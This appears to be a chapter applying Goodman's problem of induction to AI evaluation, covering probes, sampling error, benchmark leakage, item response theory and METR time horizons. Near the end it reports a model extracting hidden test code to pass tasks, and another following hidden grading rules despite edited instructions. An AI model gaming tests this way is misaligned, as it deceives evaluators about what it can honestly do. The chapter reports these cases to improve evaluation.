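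The algebra tester is in a better position here than a chemist, who cannot turn water into kerosene, because the tester can rewrite the problems. "At most three unknowns" and "at most four lines" both fitted all thirty-five results, so the formula gives each a causal power of 1. The tester can separate them by changing one feature at a time in the six problems that the model failed. Suppose the tester first shortens all six to four lines while keeping every unknown, and the model solves one. The tester then returns to the original long versions and supplies the values of enough unknowns to leave three in each, and the model solves five. The estimated power is now 1/6 for length and 5/6 for the number of unknowns. Six problems are too few for a precise figure, and supplying values also shortens the arithmetic, but the new results give a reason to prefer "at most three unknowns" that the original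 thirty-five did not.

### Natural properties

The American philosopher David Lewis ranked predicates without appealing to causes or past use. In a 1983 paper, he proposed that a small minority of properties are *perfectly natural*, and that things are objectively alike when they share them. His examples, such as mass and charge, came from physics. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how long a definition they need in terms of the perfectly natural ones. On this view, "green" is a better predicate than "grue" because greenness is more natural, whatever language we speak.

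Lewis's appeal to natural properties answers Goodman's point that a speaker brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" by mentioning a time. That speaker's definition of "green" is longer only because the language starts from the wrong words. If speakers of both languages had to define their words from the properties of light and surfaces, the definition of "grue" would be longer. Lewis also had independent reasons for believing in natural properties, since he used them to explain what laws of nature are and how words get their meanings.

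The problem for Lewis is how we can find out which properties are natural. We believe that charge is a fundamental property because theories that mention it have predicted the results of experiments well. But those experiments all took place before t, so their results fit a theory about a grue-like counterpart of charge equally well. To reject that theory, we have to assume that the properties we have been relying on are the natural ones. Lewis can say what makes our inductions good if they are good, but he cannot give us a way to test whether they are.

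Even someone who trusts physics on this point would get little help from it with an AI model. Nobody can define "has at most three unknowns" or "takes up at most four lines" in terms of mass and charge, and there is no reason to think that the feature with the shorter definition would predict better. To support a claim about a model, the theory would need a way to rank the features of problems without already knowing which problems the model solves. Ranking them by whether the model's own calculations respond to them would be more promising than ranking them by closeness to physics.

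### Bismuth and wax

John D. Norton, a philosopher of science, denied in 2003 that good inductions share one general feature. All the answers so far have been attempts to find such a feature. In Norton's *material theory of induction*, an inference is justified by a fact about its particular subject. He compares two arguments: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The arguments have the same form, but only the one about bismuth is any good. Bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally have the same melting point, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

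The fact about elements supports generalising from samples, as Goodman's overhypothesis about bags of marbles does. Unlike Goodman, Norton asks only whether the fact is true and what follows from it, not how often anyone has projected the word "element". He can also explain why chemists sometimes generalise confidently from one sample, while a poll needs a thousand voters.

The main objection is that the background facts themselves come from earlier inductions. Chemists learned that elements have uniform melting points by testing some elements and generalising to the rest, and that generalisation relied on a further fact. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accepted that their own view of machine learning faces the same regress. Norton replies that the sciences support one another like the stones of an arch, with no single one supporting all the rest. A sceptic will answer that a consistent system of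 grue-like beliefs could support itself in the same way. Norton's reply is therefore weak against someone who doubts all induction. But a tester rarely has to answer such a person, and in everyday disagreements it is useful to have to name the fact that an inference depends on.

For a claim about a model, the relevant background facts would be how people wrote and chose the problems, how the developers trained the model, and how its successes vary. The algebra tester already knows that changing the numbers exposed very few memorised answers. This supports a prediction about problems that differ from the solved ones only in their numbers, but gives no reason to expect success on problems with more unknowns. It would also be useful to know that the forty problems were picked at random from the hundred, if the tester had chosen them that way.

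Many claims about AI have no background fact like the one about elements to support them. For example, nobody has shown that a model that can do some legal tasks can generally do the others. Legal tasks may vary as samples of wax do, rather than being uniform like samples of bismuth.

### Disposition claims as curves

Kowalenko treats making a disposition claim as like drawing a curve through data. In the case of salt, each dot on the graph is one occasion when somebody put salt in water. Its height shows how fully and how quickly the salt dissolved, and a shaded band covers the results we are willing to call dissolving. Salt that left a large residue, or took several years to dissolve, would fall outside the band. Most of the dots lie inside it, and we attribute the few that do not to interference. To call salt soluble is to draw a line through the band and extend it in both directions,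 to tests people could have made in the past and tests they may make in future. A grue-like rival line could pass through the same dots, staying in the band until today and then leaving it.

We choose between curves by balancing how well they fit against how simple they are. One method that Kowalenko discusses is the *Akaike information criterion*, or AIC, which gives each curve a score:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

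Here p is the number of adjustable quantities in the curve and L is the probability that the curve gives to the actual results. A lower score is better. We can apply it to the algebra tester's twenty-nine successes and six failures:

| Curve | Adjustable quantities | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| One success rate for all problems | 1 | 34 |
| One rate up to three unknowns, another above | 3 | 6 |
| One rate up to four lines, another above | 3 | 6 |
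| A separate rate for each of the thirty-five problems | 35 | 70 |

The curves in the middle rows have three adjustable quantities because the tester also chose the cut-off. The criterion rightly gives a poor score to the last curve, which fits the results perfectly but merely lists them. It ranks either of the tester's signs above a single overall rate, but gives the two signs the same score because they fit equally well and are equally simple.

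It also does not deal with the claim that the model solves problems with few unknowns only until next March. If we count the date as a fourth adjustable quantity, this claim scores 8 and loses narrowly. But whether it needs an extra quantity depends on which words we start with, as it did with "green" and "grue". Kowalenko sees that the argument is circular. Philosophers appeal to real dispositions to settle which description of the data is right, but they arrive at those dispositions by fitting a curve, which requires them to have settled that question already.

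The comparison is still useful to testers because it shows how many decisions they must make before fitting the curve. In another of Kowalenko's examples, Peter's behaviour in front of a burning house with a child inside is evidence about his courage, but his opening the fridge at eight in the morning is not. Similarly, to assess a claim that a model can do legal work, we must decide which tasks test that ability, how good an answer must be to fall within the band, and which failures we may blame on interference.

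### Looking inside the model

Kinds, causes and local facts all raise the same practical question of whether we can find something in the model that produces its answers. Lewis's revised analysis of dispositions gives a pattern for this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, simplified, a thing is disposed to respond if it has some intrinsic property that would, together with the stimulus, cause the response if the thing kept that property long enough. For a live wire, the property might be having free electrons. Goodman would reject this as a definition because it uses "would", but he could accept "has free electrons" as an auxiliary predicate, provided we had checked it against wires that someone had touched.

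A language model offers many candidates for the auxiliary predicate. As it processes a question, it calculates long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which we can record before it generates any of its answer. A *probe* is a simple formula that predicts something about the model from these numbers. "Solvable by this model" is a predicate of problems, so the auxiliary predicate can be "produces activations that the probe scores highly", which sorts the problems the model has not yet tried to answer.

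Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) tested such a sign in *No Answer Needed*. They used models from three open-source families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They recorded each model's activations after it had read a question and before it produced a word, and trained probes to predict whether the answer would be correct. Probes trained on general trivia questions predicted success on new trivia questions and on several other sets of factual questions. These probes did better than the models' own statements of confidence and methods without access to the activations. Their predictions were much less reliable on questions that needed mathematical reasoning.

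For factual questions, the sign continued to work on sets that had played no part in choosing it, as we would hope of a good auxiliary predicate. The mathematics results show that an internal sign has to be projected too. The trivia results gave good support to "high-scoring questions get correct answers", but that support did not extend to every sort of question.

A probe may also detect something that does not cause the correct answers. For example, familiar topics might both produce a certain pattern of activations and make correct answers more likely, without the pattern contributing to the answers. Familiarity would then be a common cause, of the sort that van Rooij and Schulz have to exclude. Researchers can investigate this by altering the activations directly and seeing whether the answers change. A sign that is not a cause can still be useful, as a falling barometer is, but we have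 less reason to trust it in new conditions.

Goodman's ban on occult powers also applies here. If researchers call a pattern of activations "the algebra mechanism", they have to identify it by the activation values themselves and then show that it predicts further results.

Suppose the algebra tester trains a probe on some other collection of problems and then applies it to the thirty-five with known results. The probe gives a high score to thirty, of which the model solved twenty-eight, and a low score to five, of which the model solved one. The success rates are 93 per cent and 20 per cent, so the probe is a fairly good sign of success, though slightly worse on these problems than the number of unknowns. Unlike the number of unknowns, it also lets the tester score the twenty word problems that had to be left open. But if none of the thirty-five was a word problem, relying on those scores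 would be like using a probe trained on trivia for mathematics. Before classifying all twenty, the tester should give the model a few of them and compare its answers with the scores.

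## Projecting to further items of the same sort

The algebra tester was about to try a few of the twenty word problems before relying on the probe. If the tester picks the shortest ones, the results may reveal little about the rest. If the tester instead picks them at random, with every set of that size equally likely, the tester can calculate how far the results are likely to be from those for all twenty. Random sampling from a stated population is the best understood support a projection can have, and it requires no theory of what makes a problem easy for the model.

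### Samples and kinds

In his 2011 chapter "Induction, Samples, and Kinds", Peter Godfrey-Smith separates two forms of inference that philosophers often treat as one. An *inference from samples* depends on a random draw. It gets stronger as the sample grows, and it works for any well-defined class, so a poll of people born on a Tuesday is as reliable as any other poll. An *inference from kinds* depends on a reason to think that the members of a class are alike, as in Norton's example of bismuth. A single specimen may then be enough, even if it isn't chosen at random.

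A tester often needs to rely on both a random sample and a kind. Someone who gives a model 400 random items relies on the sample to draw a conclusion about the other items, and relies on copies of the model belonging to one kind to assume that another copy would do equally well.

### Does random sampling escape "grue"?

Suppose a box holds 10,000 emeralds, and we draw 400 at random and examine them before the date t in the definition of "grue". Statisticians can show by counting that, in at least about 95 per cent of the possible samples, the share of green stones is within five percentage points of the share in the box. The proof doesn't require "green" to be a natural or familiar predicate, but it does require the same stones to count as green whichever sample we draw. "Grue" fails this requirement, because which stones are grue depends on which ones we draw. If every stone in the box is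 green and nobody examines the other 9,600 before t, the 400 in our sample are grue and the rest are not.

For a similar reason, the proof does not cover predicates that we choose after seeing the results. The algebra tester picked "has at most three unknowns" because it fitted thirty-five known results, and might have picked another sign if the results had been different. To benefit from random sampling, the tester would have to check the sign on problems drawn afterwards.

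In *Random Emeralds*, Neth argues for the same difference between "green" and "grue" in terms of degrees of belief. Neth assumes that we draw at random and that learning which stones are green would not help us predict when we will draw them, so all orders of a given number of green and blue stones are equally probable. The grue hypothesis allows only one order, with the green stones first. If we draw ten stones, five of them before t, five green and five blue stones can come in 252 orders, so the grue hypothesis can have a probability of at most 1/252 before we start. The green hypothesis has no such limit, since ten green stones have only one order.

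In a smaller example, we draw four stones, two of them before t, and each number of green stones from none to four is equally probable. The green hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/5 and the grue hypothesis with 1/5 × 1/6 = 1/30. If the first two stones are green, the probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.1.

The limit on "grue" does not by itself give us reason to expect green stones. If we give equal weight to all sixteen ways of colouring four stones, we also treat every order alike, but we cannot learn from the draws, just as we could not when we gave equal weight to the thirty-two completions of the test record. The argument also needs the premise that greenness, but not grueness, is independent of the draw. According to *Counterfactuals and Grue*, a popular explanation of this difference is that an examined green emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but would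 not have been grue. Goodman's objection to "would" statements applies here too, although every opinion pollster relies on a similar premise.

Even with that premise, random sampling supports conclusions only about things we could have sampled. A sample drawn today can't include emeralds that miners dig up after t, so it doesn't answer Goodman's original question about those emeralds.

### The margin of error

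Suppose a tester draws 400 items at random from a large pool and a model gets 320 right, a score p of 0.80. The *standard error* measures how much the score would typically vary from one random sample to another:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.80 × 0.20/400) = 0.02

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, here from 0.76 to 0.84. If the tester repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on the pool.

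This calculation assumes that the tester drew each item separately. In many benchmarks, groups of items share a *template*, a pattern in which only details such as names and numbers change. Suppose the 400 items come from 40 templates with 10 items each, and the correlation between results within a template is 0.3. (It would be 0 if two items from one template were no more alike than any other two, and 1 if the model always passed or failed all ten together.) The variance, which is the square of the standard error, then grows by a factor of:

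1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

The standard error becomes 0.02 × √3.7, or about 0.038, and the interval widens to between 0.72 and 0.88. The 400 items provide as much information as about 108 independent ones. Writing ten times as many items from the same templates would only reduce the standard error to 0.035, whereas using 400 templates with one item each would bring it back to 0.02.

### These items or others like them

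The wider interval is right only for a claim about new templates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark (*benchmark accuracy*) from its accuracy on similar questions (*generalized accuracy*). The two need different margins of error.

Suppose that the model always gets 300 of the 400 items right, always gets 60 wrong, and gets the other 40 right on half its runs. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 0.80, and a score from a single run differs from that only because of luck on the 40 uncertain items. The same score of 320 can therefore support three claims with different precision:

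| Claim about | Standard error | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Further runs on the same 400 items | 0.008 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| New items from the same 40 templates | 0.017 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| Items from new templates | 0.038 | 0.72 to 0.88 |

Running every item ten times would reduce the first standard error to about 0.0025 but would leave the last almost unchanged. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer comparing models for use on new questions should therefore not rely on an interval calculated for the benchmark questions.

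Keller and colleagues recommend a *generalized linear mixed model*, which estimates each AI model's ability and each item's difficulty together. They applied it to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, and it gave narrower intervals than simple averages. The extra precision depends on further assumptions, including one about how difficulty varies across the population of items, so the method helps least where testers know little about the untested items.

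It can also show where more testing would be useful. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent on two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments were valid. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question, but less when a model answered the same question again. For projecting to new items, extra questions would therefore help more with the table problems, and extra runs more with the arguments.

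### A random sample of what?

All these intervals for new items assume random selection, but benchmark writers rarely have a list of all the relevant questions to draw from. They write some, collect others and discard those that seem unsuitable. Statisticians can still treat the result as a sample from a *superpopulation*, meaning all the questions that the same process might have produced. But nobody drew the questions at random from that imaginary population, so the interval's reliability depends on the assumption that they are typical of it.

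Selecting which questions to keep can badly distort a score. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the writers keep only the 100 it failed to make their benchmark hard. The model then scores zero, although it can answer most questions from the original source. A newer model's score on the benchmark will also differ from its score on the full thousand.

Writers may try to make a benchmark representative by balancing easy and hard questions, but they may misjudge which are which. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the writers' difficulty labels and how hard the questions were for 22 AI models.

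Random sampling is possible in some cases. A program can draw the numbers for an arithmetic template at random, and a firm can draw from its own records. In an example from *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, a law firm tests an assistant on 200 requests of each of two types and takes only one request from each client file, which avoids the clustering that templates cause. In both cases the population is narrow but exactly defined.

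### Leaked items and fresh ones

If contamination has occurred, even a random sample of published items is a poor guide to unpublished ones, because only the published items were in the model's training data. A tester who projects from the leaked items makes the same mistake as someone who has seen only cooked lobsters and concludes that all lobsters are red. "Answered correctly" is then a little like "grue", because whether it applies to an item depends on whether the item was published.

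*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaks in four public *base models*, which have had only the first, general stage of training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out its complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and in one case copied a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent.

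They then recalculated each model's average over twenty benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The new averages are too low as estimates of ability, since they would be accurate only if a model would have failed every leaked item without having seen it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the published figures imply that ERNIE got about 92 per cent of the leaked items right and about 86 per cent of the others. A test on new problems is needed to tell whether ERNIE can solve such problems without having seen them or had also memorised items that it did not write out.

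In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers, by following the original procedure for collecting photographs. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, but the researchers attributed this mainly to slightly harder photographs, since the best classifiers on the old set were still the best on the new one. A lower score on new items can therefore result from the items being harder. In 2024 another group wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K to check whether models had memorised answers.

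A recent successor, MaxxBench, makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8 per cent on the original tasks and 62.5 per cent on the changed ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8 and 68.0 per cent. These drops suggest that the models were too closely adapted to the originals, though the changes may also have made some tasks harder. A tester could check this by taking a model that finished training before the originals came out and testing it on both versions. If it does equally well on both, the changes probably did not add much difficulty.

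There is more direct evidence about Kimi. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and specifies no vocal ranges, but when the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden grading test checks. This is weak evidence on its own, because any harmony textbook gives singers' usual ranges. An earlier study provides stronger evidence. It found that Kimi K3.1 still followed hidden rules after someone had edited the task to contradict them.

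A developer can also raise a score without using any test items, by training the model heavily on similar ones. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls this *biased overtraining* and distinguishes it from contamination. Its own benchmark has separate editions for 2025 and 2026, so that testers can move to new material. New items will expose overtraining only if they differ from the old ones in the right way:

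| Explanation of a high score | New items, familiar templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised the items | Score falls | Score falls |
| Developers trained it heavily on these templates | Score holds | Score falls |
| It can solve problems of this sort | Score holds | Score holds |

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* therefore recommends testing claims about new templates by keeping whole templates out of development, rather than a random selection of items from every template. Suppose a new training method raises a model's score from 60 to 80 per cent on familiar templates but only from 60 to 62 per cent on held-out ones. The gain is real but almost entirely confined to the familiar templates.

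### A steady average over unstable items

A score can also hold steady while the model's performance on individual items changes. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. They tested eight models, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Each model answered each question twenty times without the extra text and twenty times with it, using each of ten different texts twice.

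Write dᵢ for the change in a model's success rate on item i. The net change and the item-level movement over N items are:

net change = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N)/N

movement = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d_N|)/N

If one item improves by 0.2 and another worsens by 0.2, the net change is zero and the movement is 0.2. Across the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, *When benchmark inferences do not compose* reports a median net change of 0.0068, ignoring direction, and a median movement of 0.0678. Some of the movement is chance, because two sets of twenty runs will usually differ a little even if the extra text has no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance part by resampling the runs without extra text and subtracted it. The median of the corrected figures is about 0.04, several times the net change.

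An unchanged average can hide large changes on some questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's average score stayed the same to the nearest tenth of a point, but its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by about 20 points. When the researchers had it reason step by step, the drop was about 6 points.

A tester can still use a steady average to predict the average on further items from the same population. A steady average is much weaker support for calling a particular problem "solvable by this model", or for relying on the model in a long task where one wrong step could spoil the result. It is also not enough that results on individual items change little, since a model could fail the same ten items every time.

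The unstable items are hard to identify in advance. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the changes in different models, so testing one model would not show which questions to avoid with another. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) found more agreement on a benchmark of questions about documents. About a fifth of the five least stable items for one model setup were among the ten least stable for another, roughly nine times the share expected by chance. Most still did not overlap, so a tester who needs to know which problems a model can reliably solve has to run that model on them more than once.

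## Projecting to new tasks

A random sample of algebra problems can't show whether a model can solve geometry problems, because a sample supports conclusions only about the pool it came from. If geometry problems are easy to run, the tester should run some. But some tasks take weeks, need expert judges or would be dangerous to try, and for these the tester needs an auxiliary predicate. Researchers have proposed using the model's general standing on many tests, the demands of the task, or the time the task takes a skilled person.

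### A general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and suggested that a single general ability was responsible. Researchers often measure this pattern with the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that it usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in human scores.

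The share is larger for language models. Krakauer cites a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found that one factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between pairs of these tests was 0.73. Burnell and colleagues had earlier found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, in results on 34 tasks. The number of factors may therefore depend on which tests and models researchers include.

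*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. It treats this partly as a defect of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. If so, a model's high scores on all ten are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

To see what a factor implies about another test, we need the test's *loading*, λ, which is its correlation with the factor. If we measure all scores in standard deviations from the average model, then:

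predicted score = λ × factor score

typical error = √(1 − λ²)

Suppose a model's factor score is 1. The average loading in Ilić and Gignac's study was 0.81, so on a test with that loading we would predict a score of 0.81, with a typical error of 0.59. On a test with a loading of 0.2, we would predict 0.2 with a typical error of 0.98, which is hardly better than we could do without knowing anything about the model.

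Nobody can calculate the loading of a geometry test until some models have taken it. Once they have, the factor can help predict how a model that hasn't taken the test will do. If the type of task is new to every model, we have to guess the loading, and any error in the guess carries over to the prediction. Even when we know the loading, the factor only predicts how a model will do relative to others, so the model with the highest factor score may still fail the test.

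Loadings and correlations can also change as developers build different sorts of models. Krakauer used four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024, when "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began to appear.

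Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test. The better evidence comes from adding a fifth benchmark, of hard science questions, and comparing two groups of seven models. The share fell from 92 per cent in the first period to 77 per cent among models released between April and September 2024. Reasoning models cannot explain this fall because they came later. Krakauer attributes it to developers specialising, for instance by training models for code.

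Some of the agreement between tests reflects release dates, since newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer pooled nineteen models from all periods, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. After he removed each benchmark's upward trend over time, it accounted for 77 per cent. That is still a strong common factor, but the lower figure is the relevant one for a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month.

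Krakauer also argues that abilities trade off once the general factor is removed, because most correlations between the tests then turn negative. Much of this is arithmetic, since all five tests have almost equal weight in the factor. The remainders, which are what is left of a model's scores after the factor is removed, therefore add up to roughly zero, and a model with a positive remainder on one test must have negative ones elsewhere. If the remainders vary about equally, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24. The exceptions are more informative, because the remainders for competition mathematics and hard science rose and fell together, as did those for school mathematics and programming. A tester might therefore predict a new programming task better from the tests most closely related to it than from the factor alone.

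A high factor score is evidence that a model has learned more than the tricks of one benchmark. But the model may still do well only on tasks that resemble standard benchmarks, because every test used to derive the factor is a standard benchmark.

### Ability and difficulty

A factor score describes only the model. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, also gives each item a difficulty on the same scale as the model's ability. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is:

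P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is one half. Suppose θ is 1.2, b is 0.4 and a is 1.5. Then a(θ − b) is 1.2, and the model has a 77 per cent chance of answering correctly. If b were 2.0, its chance would be 23 per cent.

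The theory can predict a model's result on an item it has not been tested on, but this requires an estimate of the item's difficulty, which normally comes from other models' answers to the same item. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, point out that most versions of the theory therefore cannot predict performance on items that no model has answered. They also object that abilities and difficulties estimated this way depend on which other models and items are in the pool.

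An exception is the *linear logistic test model*, which calculates an item's difficulty from its features. Suppose earlier results show that the difficulty of an algebra problem is −2 plus 0.8 for each unknown. A problem with three unknowns then has a difficulty of 0.4, and one with five has 2.0, even if no model has been tested on either. The number of unknowns has become a graded auxiliary predicate. It doesn't help much with a geometry proof or a legal memo, so a tester who wants to project from one type of task to another needs features that all of them share.

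### Rating tasks by what they demand

Zhou and colleagues, including José Hernández-Orallo, wrote instructions for rating any text task on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, understanding other minds, and knowledge of the natural sciences. Ratings run from 0 (no demand) to "5+", and the instructions describe every level with examples. They used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and they call this set of items the ADeLe battery. On a sample of items, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people.

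To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues looked only at items on which no other demand was higher, and fitted a curve to the model's success rate at each level. The ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Their 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, illustrates this with Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta. Its average accuracy on the relevant science items was 62 per cent and its ability in natural science was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would lower its accuracy to below 40 per cent, but its success rate at each level would not change, so its ability would still be 4.3.

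The ratings help to explain results that look inconsistent when we know only the names of the benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek on four benchmarks that supposedly measure reasoning:

| Benchmark | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% |

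Someone who projected "can reason mathematically" from the first result would have been badly wrong about the last. The model's ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K item demands only 2 in quantitative reasoning and 1 in logical reasoning, while OlymMATH Hard items reach 4 or 5 on several scales. GPQA demands less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but more scientific knowledge, which may be why the model did no better on it.

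The more important test is whether the ratings predict results on unfamiliar tasks. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a simple program to predict the model's success on an item from the item's 18 demand ratings and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. They then had the program predict the model's results on whole tasks, or whole benchmarks, withheld from training.

| Items to predict | Ranking accuracy | Calibration error |
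|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Items from withheld tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Items from withheld benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The ranking accuracy (AUROC) is the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. On a withheld benchmark, the program's predicted success rates were off by about four percentage points on average, but it ranked about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. Its predictions are good enough for estimating a success rate, but they are weak evidence that the model can solve a particular problem.

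A language model trained to predict success from the full text of each question did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on withheld ones, presumably because it had learned some cues that worked only for the tasks in its training data. Using demand ratings excludes many such rival cues, because the program receives only the ratings and cannot rely on a benchmark's wording. One of the scales also rates how unusual a task is, which partly accounts for memorised answers.

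The results are less reassuring for reasoning models, the newest sort. According to the preprint, their ranking accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.11 when the researchers withheld whole benchmarks, compared with at most 0.06 for other models. The battery also has very few good items at level 5 or above. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, now about two years old, and current models may fail mainly at levels the scales barely cover.

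Zhou and colleagues chose their scales partly because people already understand terms like "logical reasoning", so Goodman might say that they chose well-entrenched predicates. Success on withheld tasks is a better reason to trust the ratings than the familiarity of the terms. But it does not rule out a rival projection for types of task that make a demand the scales omit. The current scales do not fully cover navigation, for instance, and they leave out images and robotics.

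### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A single number is easier to use than 18, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a task takes a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50 per cent time horizon* as the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself spends on it.

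METR first pays experienced programmers and other specialists to attempt most of the tasks, and takes an average of their successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve. If t is the human time, h is the horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, we can write it as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

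This is item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. If a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.7, its predicted chance of success is 50 per cent on a four-hour task, 80 per cent on a one-hour task and 20 per cent on a sixteen-hour task. Its 80 per cent horizon is about one hour.

The time a task takes people has the main advantage of an auxiliary predicate, because we can measure it without running a model on the task. But it only roughly separates the tasks a model can do from those it can't. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length separated the tasks it always passed from those it always failed.

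In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how difficulty changes with the time a task takes humans, using the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere, whereas METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Progress from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than progress from thirty minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

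The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, but only because those margins were wide.

The intervals became wider still as models improved. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is so wide because the task set contained few very long tasks and the human times for those were more often guesses.

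How testers score cheating can matter even more. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. As with "bends" and "flexes", the result depends on the choice of manifest predicate, here by a factor of more than twenty. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for predicting honest work but may underestimate a model that could have succeeded honestly if it had tried.

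*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results, which use a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

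### Tasks that a program can check

METR's earlier tasks came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They were also self-contained, and a program could check whether the model had succeeded. The results therefore fitted two claims equally well: that a model can do tasks of a certain length, and that it can do tasks of that length *if a program can check the answer*.

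There were already reasons to take the narrower claim seriously. METR found that horizons in other domains grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Models also did worse on messier tasks and when people judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Training may explain this, since developers can more easily reward a model for success when a program can check for it.

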